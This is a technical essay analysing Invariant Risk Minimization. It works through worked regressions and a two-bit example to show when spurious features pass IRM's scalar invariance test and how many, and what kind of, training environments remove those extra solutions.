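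The two problems have the same solutions because the derivation uses only variances and correlations. It applies to any problem in which X1, X2 and Y have mean zero and unit variance, X1 and X2 are independent given Y, and only b_e changes between environments. If the mean of X1 given Y is also proportional to Y, as in both problems here, the correlation between the features is a·b_e, and the same four linear predictors pass the scalar test, with the same cutoff at a² = ½.

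## Why the spurious feature passes the invariance test

Call the problems just described, with unit variances and only b_e changing between environments, the standardised family. For a predictor f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, the scalar test compares two averages:

E_e[fY] = a·w1 + b_e·w2

E_e[f²] = w1² + w2² + 2a·w1·w2·b_e

Their ratio, E_e[fY]/E_e[f²], is the best multiplier for f in environment e, and it has to be 1 in every training environment.

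### Two changes that cancel

Suppose b_e rises, so that X2 becomes more correlated with the label. The predictor's covariance with the label, E_e[fY], then rises at the rate w2, which on its own would make a multiplier above 1 optimal. But X2 also becomes more correlated with X1, because both follow the label. The two terms of f then have the same sign more often, so the predictions spread out and E_e[f²] rises at the rate 2a·w1·w2, which on its own would make a multiplier below 1 optimal.

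The test can detect a change in b_e only through the difference between these rates, which is w2·(1 − 2a·w1). The difference is zero if the predictor ignores X2 (w2 = 0), or if w1 = 1/(2a), whatever the value of w2. In the second case, the X1 term of the predictor has a covariance of a·w1 = ½ with the label, which cancels the factor of 2 that arises because the product of the two terms appears twice in f².

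Equal rates keep the gap between the two averages constant, but the test also requires the gap to be zero. The weight on X2 makes it zero. For example, in an environment with b_e = 0, X2 is pure noise. With a = 0.8, the extra solution gives X1 a weight of 0.625 instead of the optimal 0.8. The term 0.625·X1 alone is too small, and its best multiplier is 0.5/0.391 = 1.28. Adding 0.331·X2 contributes noise with variance 0.109, which raises E_e[f²] to 0.5 and lowers the best multiplier to 1. When a² is below ½, the weight 1/(2a) is too large for X1 alone, so the best multiplier is already below 1. Adding noise lowers it further, so no extra solution exists.

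The next table compares the positive extra solution with the two-bit example's ERM predictor, which has weights of 0.692 and 0.246. The first two rows show the training environments, and the last shows the test environment.

| b_e | Extra solution: E[fY] and E[f²] | Best multiplier | ERM: E[fY] and E[f²] | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.698 and 0.698 | 1 | 0.701 and 0.702 | 0.998 |
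| 0.5 | 0.665 and 0.665 | 1 | 0.676 and 0.675 | 1.002 |
| 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 1 | 0.554 and 0.539 | 1.027 |
| −0.8 | 0.235 and 0.235 | 1 | 0.357 and 0.322 | 1.110 |

The extra solution's covariance with the label falls by two thirds between the first row and the last, but its best multiplier stays the same. ERM gives X2 less weight but fails the test, because its weight on X1 is above 0.625 and the two rates differ slightly (0.246 against 0.272). The size of a violation is therefore a poor measure of how much a predictor relies on the spurious feature.

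### The two-bit predictor passes only on average

The scalar test can also be written as E_e[f·(Y − f)] = 0, where each prediction error is weighted by the prediction itself. In the two-bit problem, the extra solution makes one kind of error when the features agree and another when they disagree. The table shows both for α = 0.1. The predictions and average labels are for X1 = 1, and the inputs with both signs reversed contribute the same products. The last column is the product of the share of inputs, the prediction, and the difference between the average label and the prediction.

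| Environment | Features | Share of inputs | Prediction | Average label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | agree | 0.74 | 0.956 | 0.946 | −0.007 |
| β = 0.2 | disagree | 0.26 | 0.294 | 0.385 | +0.007 |
| β = 0.25 | agree | 0.70 | 0.956 | 0.929 | −0.018 |
| β = 0.25 | disagree | 0.30 | 0.294 | 0.500 | +0.018 |
| β = 0.9 | agree | 0.18 | 0.956 | 0 | −0.164 |
| β = 0.9 | disagree | 0.82 | 0.294 | 0.976 | +0.164 |

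The predictor is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree. Both errors grow as β rises, and they cancel in every environment. Multiplying all the predictions by a single number can't help, because shrinking them corrects the first error and worsens the second.

An unrestricted head can correct the two errors separately, by mapping 0.956 to a lower number and 0.294 to a higher one, so unrestricted IRM rejects the predictor. In this problem, a cubic head is as flexible as an unrestricted one, because a predictor on two bits takes at most four values and a cubic polynomial can map them to any four outputs.

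However, the evidence in the training data is weak. The best free head lowers the extra solution's loss by 0.001 at β = 0.2, where the loss is 0.151, and by 0.007 at β = 0.25, where it is 0.167. At β = 0.9 it would lower the loss by 0.273, from 0.382 to 0.110.

### Gaussian features with the same correlations

The same four linear predictors pass the scalar test if we replace the bits with Gaussian variables that have the same variances and correlations:

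X1 = Gaussian noise with variance 1

Y = a·X1 + Gaussian noise with variance 1 − a²

X2 = b_e·Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1 − b_e²

What follows is a calculation from the definitions; neither Kamath and colleagues nor Huh and Baidya work through this case.

With jointly Gaussian variables of mean zero, a linear predictor that passes the scalar test is also calibrated. The extra solutions therefore satisfy E_e[Y | f] = f in every environment, and unrestricted IRM admits them. What changes between environments is how widely the labels scatter around the prediction. The conditional variance is

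Var_e(Y | f) = 1 − E_e[fY]²/E_e[f²] = 1 − E_e[f²]

For the stable-feature predictor this is 1 − a², and for an extra solution it is ½ − b_e·w2. With a = 0.8:

| Conditional variance of Y given f | b_e = 0.6 | b_e = 0.5 | b_e = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra solution, positive | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.765 |
| Extra solution, negative | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |

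The half-squared losses are half of these numbers, the same as in the two-bit problem, so the positive extra solution again has a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses X1 alone. Any predictor that unrestricted IRM selects here must therefore use X2.

The two-bit and Gaussian problems differ in how many inputs share a prediction. In the two-bit problem, the extra solution gives each input its own prediction, so a head on f can correct the error at each input. With Gaussian features, a line of inputs shares each value of f. Some have a high X1 and a low X2, and others the reverse. The prediction is too high for some of these inputs and too low for others. A head that receives only f gives every input on a line the same output, so it cannot correct these individual errors, which average to zero along each line.

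A head that received X1 and X2 separately could detect the change between environments, because the regression of Y on both features has weights of 0.665 and 0.281 at b_e = 0.6, but 0.714 and 0.214 at b_e = 0.5. Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of Y given each subset of the inputs across environments. Even if we compare only the conditional means, {X2} and {X1, X2} both fail. The spurious feature passes only because IRM can combine the features into one number before it applies the test, and that freedom made IRM attractive for images.

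This does not contradict a theorem by Wald and colleagues, which assumes that the mean of the label differs between environments. They study a Gaussian regression in which the stable features cause the label and the label causes the spurious ones, and prove that a linear predictor calibrated in enough environments gives the spurious features zero weight. When the label means differ, calibration constrains the intercept of the line E_e[Y | f] as well as its slope. In the standardised family all means are zero, so every intercept is zero for any choice of weights, and calibration constrains only the slope. The theorem also needs at least four environments when there is one feature of each kind. One version adds the requirement that the conditional variance be equal across environments, which would rule out the extra solutions here.

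Squared loss makes this gap possible. *GRIT* (2025) explains that the best unrestricted predictions under squared loss determine the label's conditional means but do not constrain its higher moments.

### Is the linear head at fault?

Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between linear-head IRM and unrestricted IRM. Their two-bit example supports this well, since allowing an unrestricted head is enough to remove every extra solution. They conclude that people need practical algorithms for some class of nonlinear heads.

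Restricting the head can also cause the opposite error, which is to reject a representation whose relation to Y is invariant. *GRIT* gives an example in which a feature Z takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, symmetrically, and Y = Z³ in every environment. Only the probability t that |Z| = 2 changes between environments. The best linear head on Z has slope (1 + 15t)/(1 + 3t), which is 2.5 at t = 0.2 and 3.8 at t = 0.8, so linear-head IRM rejects the representation Z. It still admits the predictor Z³, because the representation may compute the cube. If the representation is flexible enough, restricting the head to be linear can enlarge the set of feasible predictors but cannot shrink it.

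This diagnosis does not extend to the Gaussian family, where the best head of any kind on f is f itself, so the restriction to linear heads does not explain the extra solutions. Kamath and colleagues' evidence comes from a binary label, for which a fixed conditional mean implies a fixed conditional distribution, and from a predictor that gives every input a different output. A more flexible head helps when the errors that cancel belong to different predictions, but not when they cancel among inputs that share a prediction.

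### Is the comparison at fault?

Huh and Baidya trace the problem to how IRM arrives at invariance. They rewrite the constraint as a requirement that a small change to the outputs of f, by any function of those outputs, leave the loss in each environment unchanged to first order. For squared loss, this gives E_e[Y | f] = f in each environment separately. The constraint never compares these conditional expectations across environments directly. They agree only because each must equal the same function f, which Huh and Baidya call a "single point of failure".

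With a linear head, the only change left to test is a rescaling of f, so the condition becomes E_e[fY] = E_e[f²]. The right-hand side is now an average over environment e, so it changes with the environment. In the main example, both sides fall from 0.698 to 0.665 between the training environments. The condition therefore holds in each environment, since nothing requires the values to be equal across environments. The equation describes exactly how the changes cancel and which predictors will pass the test, whereas the explanation that "the head is too simple" does not identify those predictors.

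Making the conditional means agree across n environments takes n − 1 equations, but IRM imposes n because it also requires the shared value to be correct. They tested whether this extra condition was the reason the spurious feature passes. In their regression on angles, they dropped it and required only that E_e[f²] − E_e[fY] be the same in both training environments. Every predictor with w1 = 1/(2a) then passes, and the best of them puts more weight on texture, 0.45 compared with 0.236 under the original constraint. Its average training loss is 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.438 for the stable-feature predictor. Requiring equal rates of change is therefore enough to let the spurious feature in, and the extra condition only limited its weight.

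Huh and Baidya then extend the argument to richer heads, which can be any combination of a fixed list of functions. Each function contributes an equation of the same form, and both sides still depend on the environment. They conclude that IRM has no meaningful form of invariance once the head is restricted.

That conclusion is too strong. A cubic head in the two-bit problem gives equations of this kind, with averages that vary on both sides, but together they force the predictor to be calibrated in every environment. Equations between varying quantities can still be informative if there are enough of them. For continuous features, a fixed list of functions generally does not force full calibration, so the warning is reasonable there.

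The Gaussian family is again the harder case. The constraint E_e[Y | f] = f compares each environment with a fixed function, as Huh and Baidya want, and the extra solutions satisfy it. Their diagnosis explains how a restricted head can lose the invariance of the conditional mean, but these solutions keep that invariance and still rely on X2. Their proposed remedy conditions on the label instead, requiring E_e[f | Y] to be equal across environments. In the Gaussian family this average is E_e[fY]·Y, which is 0.698·Y in one training environment and 0.665·Y in the other, so the extra solution fails the requirement.

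### What "non-invariant" should mean

The Gaussian extra solution is invariant by the definition behind IRM. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) adopts that definition deliberately, assuming only that the conditional mean of the label is the same in every environment, on the grounds that all invariant learning methods share at least this assumption. On this view, the extra solution does what the method is meant to do, because its predictions are right on average in every environment. But the standard deviation of its errors rises from 0.55 and 0.58 in training to 0.87 at b_e = −0.8, while that of the stable-feature predictor stays at 0.6. Error bars fitted to the training data would therefore be much too narrow in that environment.

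A stricter definition, used in invariant causal prediction, requires the whole conditional distribution to be the same in every environment. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) applies this definition to linear models, and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) builds it into a linear-Gaussian model. The definition rules out the extra solutions, because 1 − E_e[f²] is the same in every environment only if w2 = 0. It would also rule out f = X1 in the 2019 regression.

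Whole distributions are also harder to compare than means. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* treats both definitions as settings of one test, in which a function called a kernel determines which aspects of the label's distribution the test compares. A linear kernel on the label compares only means, and a Gaussian kernel compares whole distributions. In a calibration study, two natural ways to build such a test wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

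A predictor's loss can vary across environments even when the conditional distribution of the label is fixed. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with a two-valued label and two features, each taking the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of the label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, so both features are stable, but the distribution of X2 changes. The predictor 0.3·X1 always has a loss of 0.47, while the loss of 0.3·X2 is 0.47 + 0.09·θ, where θ is a parameter of the environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If all training environments have a negative θ, IRM selects 0.3·X2, whose loss approaches that of the zero predictor as θ nears 1/3. A varying loss therefore cannot define a spurious feature, although it may be what the user cares about.

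One could also call a predictor non-invariant if it uses X2 at all. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) measures this by shuffling the spurious features across test examples, so that only a predictor that ignores them can reach the lowest error. Shuffling X2 in the Gaussian family is equivalent to setting b_e = 0. The extra solution then stays calibrated, but its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the stable-feature predictor.

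This criterion works when one knows which inputs are spurious and when each input is either stable or spurious on its own. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) gives a Gaussian example where the criterion fails. A hidden variable Z has a correlation ρ_e with the label Y that changes between environments, and the two features are X1 = Z + noise and X2 = Y − Z + noise. Their covariances with the label are ρ_e and 1 − ρ_e, so both features are spurious. But Z cancels in the sum X1 + X2, leaving Y plus noise, and the sum has the same relation to the label in every environment. The invariant predictor therefore needs both spurious features, and shuffling either one would ruin it.

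That sum combines features so that their joint distribution with the label stays fixed. The Gaussian extra solution also combines features, but it keeps only the conditional mean fixed, and only while X2 has unit variance and is related to X1 only through the label. If a new environment sets X2 to zero, which the 2019 paper allows, the extra solution becomes 0.625·X1 and the labels average 1.28 times its predictions. The stable-feature predictor remains calibrated after any change to X2.

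Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the set of possible environments. Across the standardised Gaussian family, the extra solution is invariant in its conditional mean but not in its conditional variance. If environments can change X2 freely, its conditional mean is not invariant either. Comparing conditional means across training environments from the standardised family cannot detect this, because those environments never change the scale of X2 or anything else the cancellation depends on.

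## Which differences between environments remove the extra solutions

In the standardised family, more environments do not help because they all differ in the same way. Other differences do help, and we can find out which by writing the constraint as a polynomial in whatever changes. Suppose that environments differ only in a number t, such as a variance or a slope. For a fixed predictor f, let

g(t) = E_t[f²] − E_t[fY]

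The predictor passes the scalar test in an environment if g(t) = 0 there. In the linear regressions below, g is a polynomial in t whose coefficients depend on the weights of f. If a polynomial of degree k is zero at k + 1 different values of t, all its coefficients are zero. So k + 1 different environments give k + 1 equations in the weights, and further environments of the same kind add no new constraints. An extra solution remains only if its weights satisfy all of these equations.

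### Changing the overall scale

In the introductory regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, σ² is the variance of both X1 and the label noise, while the noise in X2 always has variance 1. The constraint is

w2² + σ²·(w1² + 2w2² + 2w1·w2 − w1 − 2w2) = 0

This polynomial has degree 1 in σ², so if it is zero in two environments with different values of σ², both of its coefficients must be zero. The first condition gives w2 = 0, and the second then reduces to w1² = w1. The only remaining solutions are the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor (1, 0).

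The noise in X2 adds w2² to E[f²] and nothing to E[fY], whatever σ² is. Every other term is proportional to σ², so no choice of weights can offset w2² in both environments.

It matters that σ² changes two variances at once. Suppose instead that X1 always has variance q, and only the variance n of the label noise changes. The constraint is then

(q·w1² + (q + 1)·w2² + 2q·w1·w2 − q·w1 − q·w2) + n·(w2² − w2) = 0

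The coefficient of n is zero at w2 = 1 as well as at w2 = 0. A predictor with w2 = 1 contains the label noise with coefficient 1, so a change in n moves E[f²] and E[fY] by the same amount. The constraint then reduces to q·w1² + q·w1 + 1 = 0, which has real solutions if q is at least 4. At q = 4, for example, the predictor X2 − 0.5·X1 has E[f²] = E[fY] = n + 2, so it satisfies the constraint at every level of label noise.

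Changing only the noise in X2 is more effective. If that noise has variance t, then t appears in the constraint only in the term t·w2², so two environments with different values of t are enough to force w2 = 0.

### Changing the slope of the spurious feature

Now let the environments differ in how strongly X2 responds to the label:

X1 = Gaussian noise with variance 1

Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance 2

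X2 = b_e·Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

Here b_e is a slope and not a correlation, because X2 and Y do not have unit variance. The constraint has degree 2 in the slope:

(w1² + w2² − w1) + b_e·w2·(2w1 − 3) + 3b_e²·w2² = 0

Three different slopes force all three coefficients to zero. The last coefficient being zero gives w2 = 0, and again only the zero predictor and (1, 0) remain.

Two slopes give only two equations. With slopes of 1 and 2, subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by w2 leaves 2w1 + 9w2 = 3. Combining this with either equation gives two extra solutions, with weights (w1, w2) of about (−0.704, 0.490) and (1.048, 0.100). Both have a lower total training loss than the stable-feature predictor.

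For either extra solution, g is a quadratic in the slope b with zeros at 1 and 2, so it equals 3w2²·(b − 1)(b − 2). A third environment with any other slope therefore always rules out both solutions, but the evidence is much clearer at some slopes than at others. For the predictor (1.048, 0.100), the best multiplier is 1.005 at a slope of 1.5 and 0.80 at a slope of −1.

Some pairs of slopes leave no extra solutions. With slopes of 1 and −1, the subtraction gives w1 = 1.5, and the remaining equation, 0.75 + 4w2² = 0, has no real solution. The variance of X2 is 4 in both environments, so rescaling the variables turns this into a standardised problem. The squared correlation between X1 and Y is 1/3, below the cutoff of ½ for extra solutions.

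### Keeping the variances fixed

Written in the same form, the constraint in the standardised family is

(w1² + w2² − a·w1) + b_e·w2·(2a·w1 − 1) = 0

The spurious feature X2 is again b_e times the label, plus noise, but the noise variance is now 1 − b_e², which keeps the variance of X2 at 1. This removes the b_e² term, which forced w2 = 0 in the previous regression. Two equations remain however many environments we add, and the extra solutions satisfy both.

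People often rescale inputs to unit variance, but doing so separately in each environment discards the change in scale that would have exposed the spurious feature. For example, if we reduce the variance of the label noise from 2 to 0.5 in the regression with changing slopes, three slopes still leave only the zero predictor and (1, 0) when we use the raw data. If we first rescale X2 to unit variance within each environment, the predictors (0.75, 0.433) and (0.75, −0.433) also satisfy the constraint for every slope. Dividing X2 by the same number in all environments does not add solutions.

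### Uncorrelated inputs

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, study a regression in which the label's causes can change their effect. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and unit variance, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weight of X1 is the same everywhere, and the other weights vary between environments. With two inputs,

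Y = m·X1 + u_e·X2 + noise

X2 is a cause of the label here and not an effect of it, but it is spurious in the sense used so far, because its relation to the label changes. The constraint is

(w1² + w2² − m·w1) − u_e·w2 = 0

This is a circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (m, u_e). Two such circles meet only at the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor (m, 0), so two environments are always enough.

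In the standardised family, changing b_e affects both E[f²] and E[fY], and the two effects can cancel. Here the inputs are uncorrelated, so E[f²] = w1² + w2² in every environment, but E[fY] changes between environments whenever X2 has nonzero weight.

The table collects the four regressions. The third column lists the expressions that must be zero once there are enough environments.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Expressions that must be zero | Environments required | Feasible linear predictors |
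|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 and of the label noise, together | Noise in X2 | w2²; w1² + 2w2² + 2w1·w2 − w1 − 2w2 | 2 | Zero and (1, 0) |
| Slope of X2 on Y | Noise in X2 | w1² + w2² − w1; w2·(2w1 − 3); 3w2² | 3 | Zero and (1, 0) |
| Correlation of X2 with Y | Variance of X2 | w1² + w2² − a·w1; w2·(2a·w1 − 1) | No number removes the extra solutions | Zero, (a, 0) and, if a² > ½, two extra solutions |
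| Effect of X2 on Y | Variances, and zero correlation between inputs | w1² + w2² − m·w1; w2 | 2 | Zero and (m, 0) |

### Three or more uncorrelated inputs

Choraria and colleagues state a stronger result for any number of inputs. In their Lemma 1, they assume that every changing weight is zero in at least one training environment, so X1 alone gives the best prediction there. They conclude that only the stable-feature predictor satisfies the constraint.

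This is not quite right, because the zero predictor also satisfies the constraint. The proof loses it by setting w1 = m at the start, on the grounds that this lowers the loss, and only then applying the constraint. Without that step, the special environment requires only that

w1² + w2² + … + w_c² = m·w1

where c is the number of inputs. This describes a sphere, not a single point.

With two inputs, the omission is harmless because the loss rules out the zero predictor. With three inputs, there can be infinitely many feasible predictors even when the lemma's assumption holds. For example, let the label's weights be (1, 0, 0) in one environment and (1, 1, 1) in the other. The predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.354·X2 − 0.354·X3 has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the label in both environments, so it is feasible, and it lies on a circle of other feasible predictors.

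The lemma is wrong about the feasible set, but it is right that IRM selects the stable-feature predictor under its assumption. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, E[f²] is the squared length of the weight vector. A feasible predictor's loss is half the label's variance minus half this squared length, so IRM selects the longest feasible weight vector. In the special environment, the squared length equals m·w1. Since |w1| cannot exceed the vector's length, that length is at most |m|, and only the stable-feature predictor reaches this maximum.

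That is enough for the paper's purpose. Choraria and colleagues argue that IRM discards useful causes whose effects vary, and they propose imposing the constraint only on a group of environments that resemble the test environment. In their theorem about such groups, they make a similar assumption about one environment in the group, and the same argument about length applies.

If no special environment exists, IRM can select a predictor that uses the inputs whose weights change. Suppose the label's weights are (1, 1, 0) in one environment and (1, 0, 1) in the other. In both environments, the variance of the predictor X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·X3 and its covariance with the label are both 1.5, and its loss is 0.25 lower than the stable-feature predictor's.

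Removing every solution except the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor requires more environments. Subtracting the first environment's constraint from each of the others gives linear equations in the weights on the changing inputs. There are c − 1 such weights, so forcing them all to zero takes c − 1 independent equations, and therefore at least c environments.

### The general-position guarantee

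Arjovsky and colleagues wanted one condition that covers all linear problems. Their theorem assumes that the label is a fixed linear function of some hidden stable variables, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those variables. The learner observes d inputs, which are linear mixtures of the stable variables and other variables that may correlate with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover the stable variables from these inputs.

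The condition is easiest to state in terms of gradients. For a linear predictor with weights w, the gradient of the loss in environment e is the vector

G_e(w) = E_e[X·Xᵀ]·w − E_e[X·Y]

The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Multiplying w by a number slightly above 1 moves it along its own direction, so the scalar test requires the gradient to be perpendicular to w in every environment. With two inputs, the gradients at a non-zero feasible w must therefore all lie on one line through the origin.

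General position rules this out. For a representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, the assumption has two parts:

- The number of training environments is greater than d − r + d/r.
- At every w other than the stable-feature predictor, the environments' gradients span more than d − r dimensions.

Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees that a representation of rank r that passes the linear-head test in the training environments is invariant in all environments. If a representation passes, every gradient lies in the subspace it discards, which has only d − r dimensions. Gradients that span more than d − r dimensions cannot fit in that subspace, so w must be the stable-feature predictor. The theorem does not exclude the zero predictor because its representation in the scalar test has rank zero.

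With two inputs and a scalar head, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments. It requires fewer at higher ranks. In simulations with 20 inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues used only three environments, although their theorem requires 13 at rank 10 and 40 at rank 1. IRMv1 still recovered the stable weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. They call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments are often enough.

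They also prove that the second part of the assumption almost always holds once there are enough environments. For fixed covariances between the inputs and the label noise, the collections of input second-moment matrices that violate general position have measure zero. A collection drawn from a smooth distribution over all such collections would therefore violate it with probability zero.

The Gaussian version of the standardised family fits the theorem's model, since Y = a·X1 plus noise that is independent of X1. The two-bit problem does not, because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, flipping the sign of a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it. In the Gaussian family the gradient is

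G_e(w) = (w1 − a, w2) + b_e·(a·w2, a·w1 − 1)

For the positive extra solution at a = 0.8, the gradient is (−0.175, 0.331) + b_e·(0.265, −0.5). The two vectors are parallel, so the gradient lies on the same line for every b_e, and that line is perpendicular to w. Even with far more than four environments, the gradients span only one dimension, but the assumption requires two.

This is consistent with the measure-zero result. The second-moment matrix of the inputs has 1s on the diagonal and a·b_e off it, so the standardised environments trace a line segment, which has measure zero in the three-dimensional space of symmetric 2×2 matrices. "Almost all" refers to environments whose variances and covariances all vary freely. If environments differ through a single mechanism, or if someone has rescaled the inputs in each one, every environment may lie in the exceptional set.

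General position also fails in the three regressions where the extra solutions disappear, again for any number of environments. In the regression with changing scale, the gradient at (0.5, 0) is σ²·(−0.5, −1.5), so the gradients from all environments lie on one line. The same happens at (3, 0) in the regression with changing slopes, and at (m, 1) with uncorrelated inputs. These predictors are not feasible, because the line is not perpendicular to w, but general position rules out such a line at every w except the stable-feature predictor. General position is therefore sufficient to remove the extra solutions, but far from necessary. When it fails, we can still determine whether extra solutions exist by solving the equations given by the polynomial's coefficients.

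### Counting spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, obtain a smaller count for a classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the features are Gaussian and independent:

z_c has mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each of d_c dimensions

z_e has mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in each of d_e dimensions

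The features z_c are stable. The features z_e are spurious because their mean and variance may change with the environment. The learner sees a linear mixture from which both can be recovered. For E training environments, the theorem has two halves:

- If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some feasible predictor uses the spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best stable-only predictor.
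- If E > d_e and certain non-degeneracy conditions hold, every feasible linear representation with a non-zero head ignores the spurious features.

Two spurious features can each have an unstable relation to the label while their sum looks stable. Suppose there are two environments, all variances are 1, and μ_e is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. Each feature is informative in only one environment, but their sum has mean y and variance 2 in both. In a new environment with μ_e = (−1, −1), the sum would point to the wrong label.

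Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation with three stable and six spurious dimensions. With six or fewer environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the test data reversed the spurious correlations, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it did nearly as well as the best predictor that used only the stable dimensions. The 2019 theorem would have required more than nine environments for a representation of rank 3. Training was unstable, and the results depended on careful tuning of λ and the learning rate.

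The non-degeneracy conditions are stricter than they look. Write one environment's mean as a combination of d_e others, μ_a = Σ α_i·μ_i. The first condition is that the coefficients α_i do not sum to 1. The second is that the ratio

(σ_a² − Σ α_i·σ_i²)/(1 − Σ α_i)

differs between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the parameters violating these conditions have measure zero. But with exactly d_e + 1 environments the ratio is always the same, so the second condition can never hold.

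The case of one stable and one spurious feature shows why. Let the two labels be equally likely and let the predictor be f = w1·z_c + w2·z_e. Given the label, f is Gaussian with some mean y·M and variance V, and the best multiplier under the logistic loss is 2M/V. Setting this to 1 gives

w1²·σ_c² + w2²·σ_e² = 2w1·μ_c + 2w2·μ_e

If w2 is not zero, this equation makes σ_e² a linear function of μ_e. A predictor that uses z_e can therefore be feasible only if the points (μ_e, σ_e²) for all environments lie on one line. The non-degeneracy conditions rule this out. Satisfying them requires at least three environments, because any two points lie on a line.

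Two environments can leave an extra solution. Let μ_c and σ_c² be 1, and let (μ_e, σ_e²) be (1, 1) in one environment and (2, 3) in the other. The predictor 2.414·z_c + z_e satisfies the constraint in both. Its error rates are 9.6% and 6.9%, compared with 15.9% for the stable-feature predictor. Slightly different means and variances give similar solutions, so this is not a measure-zero exception. For the guarantee to hold in general, the threshold should be at least d_e + 2 environments, not d_e + 1.

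The two-bit problem has one spurious feature and keeps its extra solutions for any number of environments. This doesn't contradict the corrected theorem, because the theorem assumes a Gaussian model. Two-bit environments are all mixtures of the same two extremes, so the constraint stays a straight line in β under any loss. In the Gaussian model, changing the mean or variance creates a distribution that is not a mixture of the earlier ones.

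The loss also affects whether the extra solutions remain. Suppose we give the Gaussian features the same means and variances within each class as the two-bit features, so that μ_e = b_e and σ_e² = 1 − b_e². The points (μ_e, σ_e²) then lie on a parabola, and no three points on a parabola lie on a line, so under the logistic loss three different environments remove every predictor that uses X2. Under the squared loss, the scalar test depends only on the variances and correlations, so the extra solutions remain however many of these environments we use.

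### From training environments to unseen ones

Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments indexed by a parameter θ, with finitely many possible inputs and labels. They ask when a predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint in the training environments also satisfies it in the rest of the family.

Even if the distribution changes continuously with θ, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments may not be invariant across the rest. One counterexample is a path through two-bit problems. While θ is below ¼, the stable feature's error rate α stays at 0.1 and only β changes. After that, β stays at 0.3 and α changes. A learner trained on all of the infinitely many environments in the first part could correctly find that 0.8·X1 is invariant there, but it stops being invariant as soon as θ passes ¼.

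A stronger assumption is that every probability is an analytic function of θ, which means that a power series describes it near each point. Polynomials are analytic, for example. An analytic function cannot be zero throughout an interval and then become non-zero, and this rules out the sudden turn in the counterexample. Under this assumption, Kamath and colleagues prove two results:

- For unrestricted IRM, almost any two different training environments give the same feasible set as the whole family.
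- For linear-head IRM, the feasible sets are the same if the training environments fill a set of positive measure, such as an interval of values of θ.

The results differ because an unrestricted head reduces the problem to ways of grouping the inputs. There are finitely many groupings, and almost every pair of environments rules out all the non-invariant ones. This argument does not work for linear-head IRM, which has to rule out a continuum of predictors. If every probability is a polynomial of degree k in θ, so is the constraint for any fixed predictor, and k + 1 environments determine the linear-head feasible set of the whole family. This is a much better bound than an interval gives.

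With infinitely many possible inputs, their proof for unrestricted IRM also needs an interval of environments (or another set of positive measure), and they leave open whether finitely many could suffice. The regression with changing slopes suggests that two are not enough. Its variables are Gaussian, so the extra solutions at slopes 1 and 2 are calibrated in both environments and satisfy the IRM constraint even with an unrestricted head, but they violate it at every other slope. The same is true of nearby pairs of slopes. This is not strictly a counterexample, because their result for infinite spaces assumes bounded labels and Gaussian labels are unbounded.

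These results concern whether the feasible set stays the same outside the training environments. A feasible set can stay the same and still contain unwanted predictors, as in the two-bit problem.

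## How the mix of environments decides which predictor is chosen

When the feasible set contains several useful predictors, IRM picks the one with the lowest total training loss. The choice therefore depends on which environments are in the training set and how heavily each is weighted, even if neither affects which predictors are feasible.

Since a feasible predictor has E_e[f²] = E_e[fY], its half-squared loss is

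L_e(f) = ½(E_e[Y²] − E_e[fY])

The first term is the same for every predictor. IRM therefore picks the feasible predictor with the largest total E_e[fY], which is also the one with the largest total E_e[f²].

In the 2019 regression, the mix of environments doesn't affect which predictor IRM picks. The zero predictor and f = X1 are the only feasible linear predictors, so IRM picks f = X1 however we weight the environments. Changing the mix doesn't fix ERM either, because, as Lopez-Paz notes, minimizing the training error over any combination of those environments favours using the spurious correlations too. In the standardised family, however, the mix can change which feasible predictor IRM picks.

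### A threshold for the average correlation

In the standardised family, E_e[fY] = a·w1 + b_e·w2. This is linear in b_e, so the total depends on the environments only through their average correlation, which we can call b̄. The stable-feature predictor has E_e[fY] = a². If a² > ½, there are also two extra solutions, and the better of them is the one whose weight on X2 has the same sign as b̄. Its average E_e[fY] is larger than a² if

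½ + |b̄|·√(2a² − 1)/(2a) > a²

which simplifies to

|b̄| > a√(2a² − 1)

Call the right-hand side T. Among linear predictors, IRM picks an extra solution exactly when |b̄| is above T.

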